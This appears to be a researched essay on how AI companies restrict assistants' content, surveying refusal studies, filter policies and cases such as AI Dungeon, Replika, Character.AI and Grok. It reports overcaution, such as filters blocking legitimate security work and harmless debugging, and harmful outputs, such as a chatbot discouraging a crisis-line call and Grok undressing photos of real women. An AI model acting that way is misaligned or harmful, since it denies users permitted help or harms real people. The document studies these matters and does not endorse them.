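Because its assistant writes the answer, the company also has more choices than a forum moderator, who can usually only keep, hide or delete a post. The assistant can answer part of a request, give a milder version or explain what it won't do.

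A company can also change these rules with less risk of a protest. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a system that regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models, and it refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. But the system also detected changes OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Tumblr's users could see their friends' posts disappear when it banned sexual images, but an assistant's users see only their own refusals, so they may mistake a new rule for an isolated error.

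### Requests for dangerous abilities

A web filter blocks existing pages, but an AI model may be able to do new work for an attacker, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writing a program to exploit it. Zittrain's assumption that failures in information technology rarely injure anyone is weaker for such a model.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has already held back models for this reason. In April 2026 it judged its Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for public release and gave it to about 50 industry partners to strengthen their defences, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei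 announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of its most advanced new models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure safety and security measures keep up with development.

The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, separate from the pause on releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Only the pause on releases depends on how well the company can block users' harmful requests.

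These filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic sorts computer security requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories. The filters are meant to block everything in the most dangerous category, such as writing ransomware. They also block riskier work that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, until the company has a better way to know who is asking. In the next category, which includes scanning public systems, most uses are defensive, but the filters still block a large fraction of requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin can include even harmless requests, such as help with debugging a program.

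SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, act in about 5% of sessions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers. If these cases were evenly spread, someone with 20 sessions a week would trigger the safeguards about once a week. In practice, a security researcher may trigger them every day and a novelist never.

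A company that holds a model back can lose customers if a rival releases an equally good one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But Amodei's essay contained several announcements, and a day's share price is weak evidence about customers.

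Leading developers are pushed to restrict dangerous abilities because most of the possible victims aren't their customers, but this gives them little reason to refuse erotica or cruel jokes. A company could be very strict about cyberattacks and still permissive about fiction, so a pause like Anthropic's is poor evidence that restricted assistants will win disputes over lawful but offensive material.

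### Measuring what happens after a refusal

Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, because the two groups asked for different things. Someone who only wants to see whether a chatbot will swear may leave after one message whatever it replies. In conversations with Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After adjustment for what they had asked, the gap shrank to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

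Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, makes this adjustment by using the randomness in how models write. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil the same request in another. For example, ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 opened with the same request for a story, based on the film *Encanto*, in which the heroine hypnotizes her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance decides which users are refused, comparing what the refused users and the others did next is rather like running an experiment.

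For each conversation, let *T* be 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal, and let *Y* be 1 if the user then sends another message. Kireyev estimates

*τ* = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1],

where *Y*(1) is what the user does after a refusal and *Y*(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer. The average covers only conversations in which the model did refuse. If *τ* is −0.10, then out of every 100 refusals, ten more users stopped than would have stopped after an answer.

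Identical requests are too rare to provide the whole estimate, so Kireyev also uses a statistical model that predicts, from a request's content and riskiness, how likely the user was to continue after an answer. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the prediction was 29%. That user left, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.29. For the one user who got the story, the prediction was 37%, but that user also left. Errors like this one, made when the user got an answer, show that the predictions were too high, so Kireyev uses them to reduce the estimated loss. Across all 36,410 conversations with that version of GPT-4, the estimated loss was 13.4 percentage points.

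Kireyev studied 15 models in two public collections of conversations. One collection came from a research website where people tried different models in 2023, and the other from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models from 2023 to mid-2025. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so the study produced 19 estimates. Thirteen were precise enough to be useful, and seven of those showed a significant loss.

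| Model | Source of the conversations | Loss in users who continued (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Free chatbot, risky requests only | 17.4 | 6.5 to 28.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Free chatbot, risky requests only | 13.4 | 7.1 to 19.7 |
| Vicuna-33b | Research website | 11.9 | 7.7 to 16.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Free chatbot, risky requests only | 9.8 | 4.9 to 14.8 |
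| GPT-4o | Free chatbot, general traffic | 7.6 | 2.7 to 12.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | Research website | 7.1 | 1.4 to 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | Free chatbot, risky requests only | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.4 |

The other six estimates ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 8.2, and none was clearly different from zero. The apparent gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo came from users who were persistent, not satisfied. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused.

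With the other models too, most people who continued after a refusal were still trying to get the same thing. Across the 13 estimates, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. The loss of satisfied users may therefore be larger than the loss of messages.

Even a large loss per refusal can be small in total if refusals are rare. In the general traffic, GPT-4o refused a risky opening request in 540 of 14,848 conversations. A loss of 7.6 points means that about 41 conversations, or 0.3% of the total, ended early because of those refusals. Someone who mainly wants erotica would meet refusals far more often, so a companion app could lose a much larger share of its conversations than a homework tutor.

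### What the next message can't show

RAW measures whether a user sends the next message, not whether anyone cancels an account. A user may abandon one conversation and start another an hour later, or keep chatting and cancel a subscription at the end of the month. The free chatbot had no subscriptions. Kireyev also warns that the users of both sites were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

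Many of the conversations also involve models that are now several years old. The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, and its estimated loss was only 0.2 points, which is compatible with no loss. The estimates for the GPT-4 line also fell from 17.4 to 9.8 points between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions. Users getting used to refusals, better refusals, or a change in who was using the chatbot could each explain this decline. The last is possible because the results for GPT-4o differed by almost 5 points between two groups of users.

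The method works worst for the strictest assistants. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had too few comparable answers to get a precise estimate. If an assistant refuses every request for erotica, there are no answers to compare the refusals with. RAW therefore measures inconsistent refusals better than it measures the firm rules that most clearly separate restricted assistants from permissive ones.

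The conversations could also differ in hidden ways, such as a style of writing that makes the assistant more likely to refuse and the user more likely to leave. To overturn six of the 13 estimates, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. A weaker one could overturn the other seven.

### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a program to separate refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as a model saying it can't look up today's gold price.

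| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

People preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer 4% of the time, and a technical refusal 13% of the time. They seem to mind more when a model won't help than when it can't, possibly because an ethical refusal can sound like a judgment of the person asking.

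Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the request, and 7% when it hadn't. These refusals did better for hateful and illegal requests than for sexual or violent ones, although the hateful and sexual categories had only about 40 cases each. This fits the distinction between bomb recipes and erotica, since people may accept a refusal more readily when they can see whom it protects.

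About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to requests the classifier had not flagged. Some involved light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. A company could probably avoid many of these refusals without giving anyone dangerous help.

The Arena probably makes refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use. Its visitors see a refusal beside another model's answer, while most people see only the refusal and may assume that every assistant would do the same. Visitors also choose to spend time testing models, and voting takes little effort. The results are good evidence that people prefer an answer to a refusal, but not of how many would switch assistants to get one.

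### Partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different kind of refusal would annoy people less. They had 480 Americans rate a total of 3,840 replies. Each participant read a request and an imaginary reason for making it. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist writing a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to use them against a group of people.

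Each reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of help with something safer, or a partial answer, which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on. Partial answers had the smallest negative effect of the four, less than half that of a flat refusal. Participants still preferred full answers, even when they were imagining a malicious reason for asking.

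The ratings depended little on the reason for the request and much more on how well the reply matched what the participant expected. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine models rarely gave partial answers by default. This may be partly because reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often gave partial answers the lowest scores.

A restricted assistant might therefore keep more of its users by refusing more tactfully. But the partial answers were deliberately vague, and the assistant never openly said it was withholding anything. A participant with an imaginary project had no reason to notice what was missing, whereas a real user might find out the next day that the advice was useless and trust the assistant less. DeepSeek's R1 is a warning, because its stock answers on Chinese politics also avoid an open refusal. The study measured reactions to a single reply,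 so it can't show whether the advantage of partial answers lasts.

### Room for weaker rivals

If people dislike refusals, a company with a strict assistant leaves some demand for its competitors to meet. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena to estimate how willing users are to make risky requests and which model they will prefer, given that it may refuse. It uses a discrete choice model, which estimates from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product.

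Suppose users make 90 safe requests and 10 risky ones, and always pick the best answer they can get. A proprietary model, whose owner keeps the weights secret, gives better answers than an open-weight one but refuses the risky requests. The proprietary model then receives 90 requests and the open one 10. If both models had to follow the same rules, the proprietary model would receive every request the rules allowed. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the percentage market shares, which gives 8,200 in the first case (90² + 10²) and 10,000 in the second (100²).

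Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates support a less extreme version of this. The proprietary models gave better answers, had larger market shares and refused more often. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for risky requests. A rule requiring every model to moderate the same way could therefore increase the proprietary models' market share and reduce competition.

These market shares come from a website where trying another model is free and takes no effort. In ordinary use, people first have to find the permissive assistant, and may have to pay for it or run it on their own computer. A uniform rule would be hard to enforce on models that people have already downloaded, so it might mainly affect the websites that offer open models to everyone else.

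People already divide their requests among assistants. In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, 58% said ChatGPT was their main one and 25% said Gemini. Claude had an overall share of 7%, but a third of the coding tasks. People choose a coding assistant for its quality rather than for what it permits, but the result shows that an assistant can attract one kind of work without being most people's first choice. A permissive assistant could do the same with erotica or violent fiction, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept most of the other requests.

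The survey also suggests that privacy could matter as much as content rules for such an assistant. In an experiment on how companies handle data, users put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping people from reading their conversations. They minded much less if other AI models read them. Users would pay more for privacy when the task was more sensitive, so a customer who wants erotica may care a great deal about whether the company's staff can read it. The experiment didn't measure what users would pay for fewer refusals, so it can't show whether privacy or content rules matter more.

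## What happened when AI products changed their restrictions?

When AI companies tightened their rules, a devoted minority of customers protested loudly, and two of the three companies below later relaxed the rules somewhat. None of the figures show that most customers left because of the rules. These cases cover months or years, so they can show more than whether users send another message after a refusal. But the companies published few numbers, and other things were usually changing at the same time.

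### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 and had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. Players who turned off the game's "safe mode" could get very explicit stories. In July 2020 the game began using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI rented to other companies. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most of these companies to use its filters, but not Latitude.

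In late April 2021, Latitude turned on a filter meant to stop sexual stories about children, without telling players first. The filter also flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose character, a mother, could no longer hug her children goodbye before work. Latitude's software banned some players by mistake. Latitude's employees also read private stories the filter had flagged, and if a flag seemed correct, they might look through the player's other stories.

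Latitude had not planned to police private stories. Its chief executive, Nick Walton, had said in February that the company would rather help players avoid content they disliked than clamp down on it. Then OpenAI objected to the stories about children. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude agreed with banning them, but had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and so had about as much power over Latitude as a card network has over a shop that can't take cash.

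The bans were especially unfair because the game's model had generated some of the offending text, so an AI Dungeon player could start an innocent scene and lose an account over the model's reply. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude then found more in OpenAI's original model. Forum moderators may also misjudge a post, but they usually know who wrote it.

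Players filled AI Dungeon's forums with complaints and gave it bad reviews. Its rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, but this was partly an organized protest and is weak evidence of how many people stopped playing. A better sign of departures is the interest in NovelAI, a rival that promised not to repeat Latitude's mistakes. Its chat group grew from zero to more than 6,000 people within days, before there was a product to try. That was almost a third of AI Dungeon's daily audience, which was more than 20,000 players according to OpenAI's website. But joining the chat group was free, and many who joined may have kept playing AI Dungeon.

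The protest was also about privacy. Just as Latitude's employees began reading flagged stories, a player revealed a security flaw that had exposed every story in the game. He had analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained sexually explicit words. For people who had written erotica, the prospect of a stranger reading it may have been worse than a blocked scene. Many players said they accepted the ban on sexual stories about children, so a more accurate filter, without employees reading private stories, might have caused much less trouble.

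In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and reached a compromise with OpenAI. According to Techdirt, a request that triggered OpenAI's filter now went to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Latitude later changed its main supplier and redesigned the game so that it didn't depend on any single supplier. Latitude regained some freedom over its content rules because it had more control over its technology than most companies that only rent a model.

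NovelAI had that control from the start because it used GPT-Neo, an open-weight model, and didn't need OpenAI's permission to compete. Some players used KoboldAI, a program that can run a model on the player's own computer. This is good evidence that open weights make it easier to start a permissive service, but weaker evidence that they lead to new uses, since NovelAI offered something AI Dungeon's players already knew they wanted.

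### Replika's change of character

Replika is an app in which people talk to an artificial companion that remembers them. In 2023, customers could pay $69.99 a year to make the companion a romantic partner. In early February that year, the company removed erotic role-play. A companion that used to write sex scenes now answered, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

The reason is disputed. Italy's data protection agency had just banned Replika, citing reports that children and emotionally fragile people could reach sexual content. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) also notes that many well-known investors avoid anything close to pornography. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the ban or investors had influenced the decision and said she wanted to set ethical standards. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, said Replika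 had encouraged sexual conversations because they helped sell subscriptions, but Kuyda disputed that too. A few months later she said the change had made the app safe and "commercially acceptable" for most users, so the company seems to have believed that moderation would help it reach a wider public.

Some Replika customers reacted as if somebody they loved had changed overnight. Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his AI companion, Lily Rose, called her "a shell of her former self". Another customer told Tong that the company had "lobotomized" his Replika. When Tumblr banned sexual images, its users lost pictures and readers, but the friends who stayed had the same personalities as before.

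This attachment can make an AI product hard to leave, even though users have no friends there. Within minutes, a customer who left Replika could find another program that would write erotica, but it wouldn't be the companion they had spent three years talking to. Butterworth was still using the app about seven weeks later, when the company reversed its decision.

In late March, Kuyda let all users who had joined before February 1, but not later ones, return to the earlier version. *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that a "low single-digit percent" of those eligible had switched back by the next day. Many of the others probably hadn't heard about the offer yet, so the final share may have been much higher.

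A small share of users can matter a lot to a company's income. Replika said in March that it had two million users, of whom 250,000 paid. Suppose all two million were eligible and 3% of them, or 60,000 people, switched back. If all of them had subscriptions, they would make up almost a quarter of paying customers and bring in about $4.2 million a year at the annual price. These are guesses, but they show why a company might make an exception for customers who looked like a tiny minority in its user statistics.

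By July 2023, Replika was claiming 500,000 paying subscribers, twice as many as in March, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). This may support the moderation claim, because the main app was still closed to new customers who wanted erotica, but the company supplied both numbers and may not have counted the same way each time. The July figure could also include people who had stopped using the app, since someone who bought an annual subscription in January and stopped in February could still have been a subscriber in July.

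By then, ChatGPT's success had also made millions of people curious about chatbots, and Replika had given its oldest customers their companions back. The company had launched Blush, a separate app for romantic and sexual relationships. It had moved its erotica there, so its growth doesn't show how a company would do if it gave up that business altogether.

Replika's current chief executive, Klochko (2026), gives a total of more than 40 million people in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*. That figure appears to include everyone who has ever joined, even those who left in 2023, so it can't show whether the app has more active users than it had before the change.

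### Character.AI without its teenagers

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with chosen personalities, such as a video-game hero's, and talk to chatbots that others have made. Tong reports that the company removed pornographic content in early 2023 and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. The company replied that it had never supported pornography. If Tong's account is right, the order of events fits the gatekeeper explanation, since investors went ahead even though customers were angry.

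Character.AI announced a larger change on October 29, 2025. Users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25, and until then they could talk for no more than two hours a day. They would keep other features, such as games and guided stories. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits.

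Megan Garcia filed the best-known lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 following months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes chatbots devoted to suicide on a service that the company called safe for teenagers. Some claimed to specialize in prevention but romanticized suicide, and one discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line. Character.AI had promised parents a moderated service and moderated it badly, which is different from openly offering a permissive product to adults who had asked for one.

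Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the teenagers were upset. It is harder to tell how many left. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the change, around 10% of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In October 2026 it told a bankruptcy court that it had about 12 million.

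If both figures are right, Character.AI lost eight million of its 20 million monthly users, or 40%. The company estimated that about two million users were minors, so their leaving would account for at most a quarter of the loss. To account for all of it, minors would have had to make up 40% of users, four times the company's estimate. That is possible, because children lie about their age, but some adults may also have left because they disliked age checks or had grown tired of the app. The court filing doesn't give the date when the company counted the 12 million.

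Revenue grew even as the number of users fell. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, takes these monthly figures from the filing:

| | Earlier | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million |
| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss | Not given | $8–9 million |

The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after it shut out teenagers, but the restriction can't have been the main cause. In August it earned about 44 cents per monthly user. At that rate, two million teenagers would have brought in about $0.9 million a month, roughly a tenth of the operating loss. All eight million missing users would have brought in about $3.5 million, before the cost of running the model for them.

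The larger problem was the cost of computing, which took up 45% of the company's spending. That was about $6 million a month, more than its entire revenue. The average active user spent two hours a day on the app. A social network would benefit from such heavy use because showing one more post costs it almost nothing, but each reply from a chatbot uses computing power. Prodigy had similar trouble when people paying a flat fee stayed in its chat rooms all day.

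Character.AI was also a weaker company than in 2023. Its founders and several researchers had left for Google in 2024. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. The failure to protect children therefore probably contributed to the bankruptcy, and the lawsuits had already begun when the company restricted children's use.

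Character.AI's bankruptcy has since given users another reason to worry about what they told their chatbots. Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026) reports that the company may sell the data of 21 million users, including their chat histories, for $10 million. The attorneys general of 42 states oppose the sale, partly because some of the conversations are from children and from people discussing their mental health. As at AI Dungeon, customers may care more about who can read their conversations than about what the chatbot refuses to say.

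### Grok's image tools

The best-known example of loosened restrictions comes from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which has presented its assistant, Grok, as a less restricted alternative to ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, xAI added an animated companion that flirted with users, then an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that allowed some nudity.

Around the end of that year, people on X began replying to photographs of real women and asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often did, and posted the results publicly under the original photograph. Some of the people pictured were children. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The company is still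 in court over nudification in Minnesota.

A private chat with an assistant usually has no bystanders to offend, but Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, often where the woman in the photograph would see them. Anyone who came to the site for news could see them too. So the episode is partly a failure of ordinary platform moderation. It is poor evidence of what would happen if an assistant wrote erotica about invented adults in a private chat, because that wouldn't humiliate a real person who hadn't consented.

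The episode shows how a company can lose the freedom to set its own rules. Although the users who made the pictures evidently liked the feature, governments were deciding within weeks of the first complaints whether people in their countries could use Grok at all.

Grok has been relatively permissive on political subjects too. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) used more than 500 prompts to rank eight models by their willingness to discuss lawful but controversial subjects. Grok 4 came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's V3.1, were the most restrictive. The organization campaigns for free speech, but its ranking illustrates that an assistant can refuse erotica and still argue either side of a political dispute.

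Loose rules haven't made Grok most people's main assistant, at least in the United States. In the June 2026 survey of American adults who use AI assistants, 83% named ChatGPT or Gemini as their main one, which leaves at most 17% for Grok, Claude and all others. Grok's share of that 17% wouldn't accurately measure demand for looser rules, because some people use Grok mainly because it is built into X. It would also omit people who turn to Grok only for what ChatGPT won't do.

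### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI planned to loosen its restrictions more carefully. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica for verified adults" by December, as part of a policy of treating adults like adults. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026) reports that in December another executive moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, and that in early March OpenAI postponed the feature again without setting a new date.

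The work seems to have been well under way. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) had found signs in February of a feature called "Naughty chats". OpenAI explained the delay by saying it wanted to concentrate on improvements that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality.

Later in March the company suspended the plan indefinitely. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, attributes the suspension to employees and investors who worried about harm to society and to OpenAI's reputation. Both explanations could be true, because a feature that only some customers want is easier to postpone if it also alarms investors.

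In September 2026, A Crítica reported that ChatGPT's adult mode had no release date but had not been cancelled. It said another obstacle was that ChatGPT operates in many countries with different laws on children, privacy and online content, so an age check that satisfies one government may not satisfy another. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stricter rules for teenagers than for adults, but by early December it had still not announced a date for the adult mode.

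OpenAI never launched the mode, so there is no before and after to compare. The closest evidence is ChatGPT's growth without it. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion at the end of September 2026. ChatGPT added those 400 million users despite disappointing the people who were waiting for erotica. It might have added more with an adult mode, or fewer if the feature had led to a scandal like Grok's.

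The growth also doesn't show that people came to ChatGPT because it refuses erotica. Most of them probably wanted help with work, school or everyday questions and never found out where its limits on sexual content were.

### Where people take the requests

Demand for sexual conversation persists even when a company decides not to meet it. Iconiq, which makes a chatbot called Kuki, told Tong that 25% of the more than a billion messages Kuki had received were sexual or romantic, although the company had designed it to deflect them. That share is close to the 31% of AI Dungeon stories that contained explicit words, but both products involve play and make-believe, so the share would be far lower for an assistant that people use to debug programs.

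People whose requests fail can try a permissive website such as NovelAI or download an open-weight model. A website still has to satisfy payment companies, as Civitai did. People who run a model on their own computer don't have to do that or trust a company's staff with their conversations.

Running a model at home also leaves almost no public record, so this part of the market is hard to measure. If 1,000 people cancel a subscription and download the same model, the company they left can count the cancellations, but nobody records how much they use the model afterwards. Download counts don't measure use, because one person may download ten models and use only one, or share a single copy with friends.

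NovelAI's early history suggests that a permissive service can find its first customers very quickly after a popular one tightens its rules, but it doesn't show that such a service can become as popular. AI Dungeon's most dissatisfied players were already used to writing long stories with a model and knew exactly what they had lost. People who had never wanted AI stories would have had no reason to sign up for NovelAI.

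### What revenue can't show

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, while OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. Both companies restrict their assistants, and Anthropic has been especially cautious about computer security. But Anthropic has far fewer ordinary users than OpenAI, so its larger revenue must come mostly from something other than popularity with the general public. The difference in revenue therefore doesn't show that customers reward restriction.

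Coding is the most likely explanation, since Claude's share of coding tasks in the June survey was much larger than its share of overall use. A company may pay much more for a tool that saves its programmers time than a household pays for help with letters and recipes. For example, an employer that spent $300 a month on each of 100 programmers would pay $30,000, while 1,000 consumers with $20 monthly subscriptions would pay $20,000 in total. Such an employer probably compares models by how often their code works, how quickly they finish and how much each task costs.

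Refusing to write erotica loses an AI company very little revenue from business customers, because hardly anybody asks for it at work. An employer may even prefer an assistant that won't write it. Other refusals can lose customers, for instance if a filter blocks a security firm's legitimate work and the firm switches to a rival. Total revenue depends on all of these effects as well as on quality and price, so it can't show whether any one restriction gained or lost customers.

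Success with business customers could also lead a company to adopt stricter rules, even if those rules did nothing to bring about the success. A company that already earns most of its money from businesses can afford to turn away people who want erotica, while a companion app may depend on them.

Adding xAI to the comparison wouldn't fix this, because Grok differs from Claude and ChatGPT in coding ability, business customers and its connection to X, as well as in what it permits. A fairer test would offer similar customers the same model at the same price under two sets of content rules. Replika came close in March 2023, when it let earlier customers choose between two versions of the same companion, but it reported a result only for the first day.

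## Forecasts for permissive and restricted assistants

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93% of web visits to seven leading general assistants in October 2026, and all three restrict explicit sexual material. The simplest forecast is that assistants like these will still lead at the end of 2028. The seven forecasts below are more specific, and each has a probability and a public measure for checking it. The probabilities are judgments based on the history, made without a statistical model. All seven forecasts run to December 31, 2028, and will be checked against the latest figures available by then.

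### Current shares of use

The visit figures are estimates by SimilarWeb, which also measured Tumblr's decline. They come from *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly report by the marketing agency Momentic. The report excludes companion services such as Character.AI and the use of Meta AI inside Meta's apps, so the shares are of visits to the seven assistants, not of all AI use.

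| Assistant | February 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Grok | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Other ways of counting give very different results. In January 2026 Grok had 3.5% of web visits but 15.2% of the app market, according to figures from the data firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) describes a third count, of combined web and app sessions for six assistants in September, in which none of ChatGPT's rivals reached 10%. A forecast that Grok would pass 10% would therefore already have come true by one of these measures but not by the other two.

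The forecasts use web visits because Momentic reports them every month for the same assistants and has figures going back to early 2025. However, web visits leave out most of the activity. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had about 61 billion web and app sessions in September, but it had only about 5.9 billion web visits.

### How earlier predictions have fared

The best-known prediction about permissive AI was Altman's promise of erotica for verified adults by December 2025, which OpenAI postponed twice and then shelved. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Engineers had trouble getting models to write explicit scenes without also producing illegal ones. Advisers worried about unhealthy attachments, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside". The age-estimation system was also wrong about 10% of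 the time, and if that rate held for minors, it would have let about one in ten into the adult mode.

When OpenAI gave up the plan, the futurist Tracey Follows predicted that most of its large competitors would also stay out of erotica, and that smaller companies would build "the equivalent of an OnlyFans but in the AI space" (Axios, *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*, 2026). The first half has held up so far. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) gives some support to the second half, reporting on a start-up that offers more than 200 models through one service. But the valuation reflects investors' hopes and doesn't measure how many people use the product. Follows gave no date or number, so her prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

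xAI made a bet rather than a prediction. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that the company loosened its rules on sexual material as part of a push to make Grok more popular. Grok's web visits reached 326 million in March 2026, then fell to 204 million in October, about the same as a year earlier. The bet doesn't seem to have produced lasting growth on the web, although xAI had restricted Grok's image tools in January, so the later figures don't show how a fully permissive Grok would have done.

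Two recent xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic was pornography, adult role-play or similar, according to a report in the technology publication The Information quoted by Gruber (2026). If half of Grok's web visits in October were of this kind, those visits made up about 1% of all visits to the seven assistants.

### The leader's default and an adult tier

There is about a 92% chance that the most-visited assistant will still block explicit sexual material by default, meaning under its published rules for an adult with a new account who hasn't changed a setting or proved their age. AOL and Facebook reached a mass market with rules against some lawful material, and ChatGPT added 400 million weekly users in a year without its adult mode. Even if Gemini or Claude overtook ChatGPT, the leader would probably still be restricted. The forecast is most likely to be wrong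 if OpenAI decides that its age estimates are good enough and loosens the rules for everyone its system identifies as an adult.

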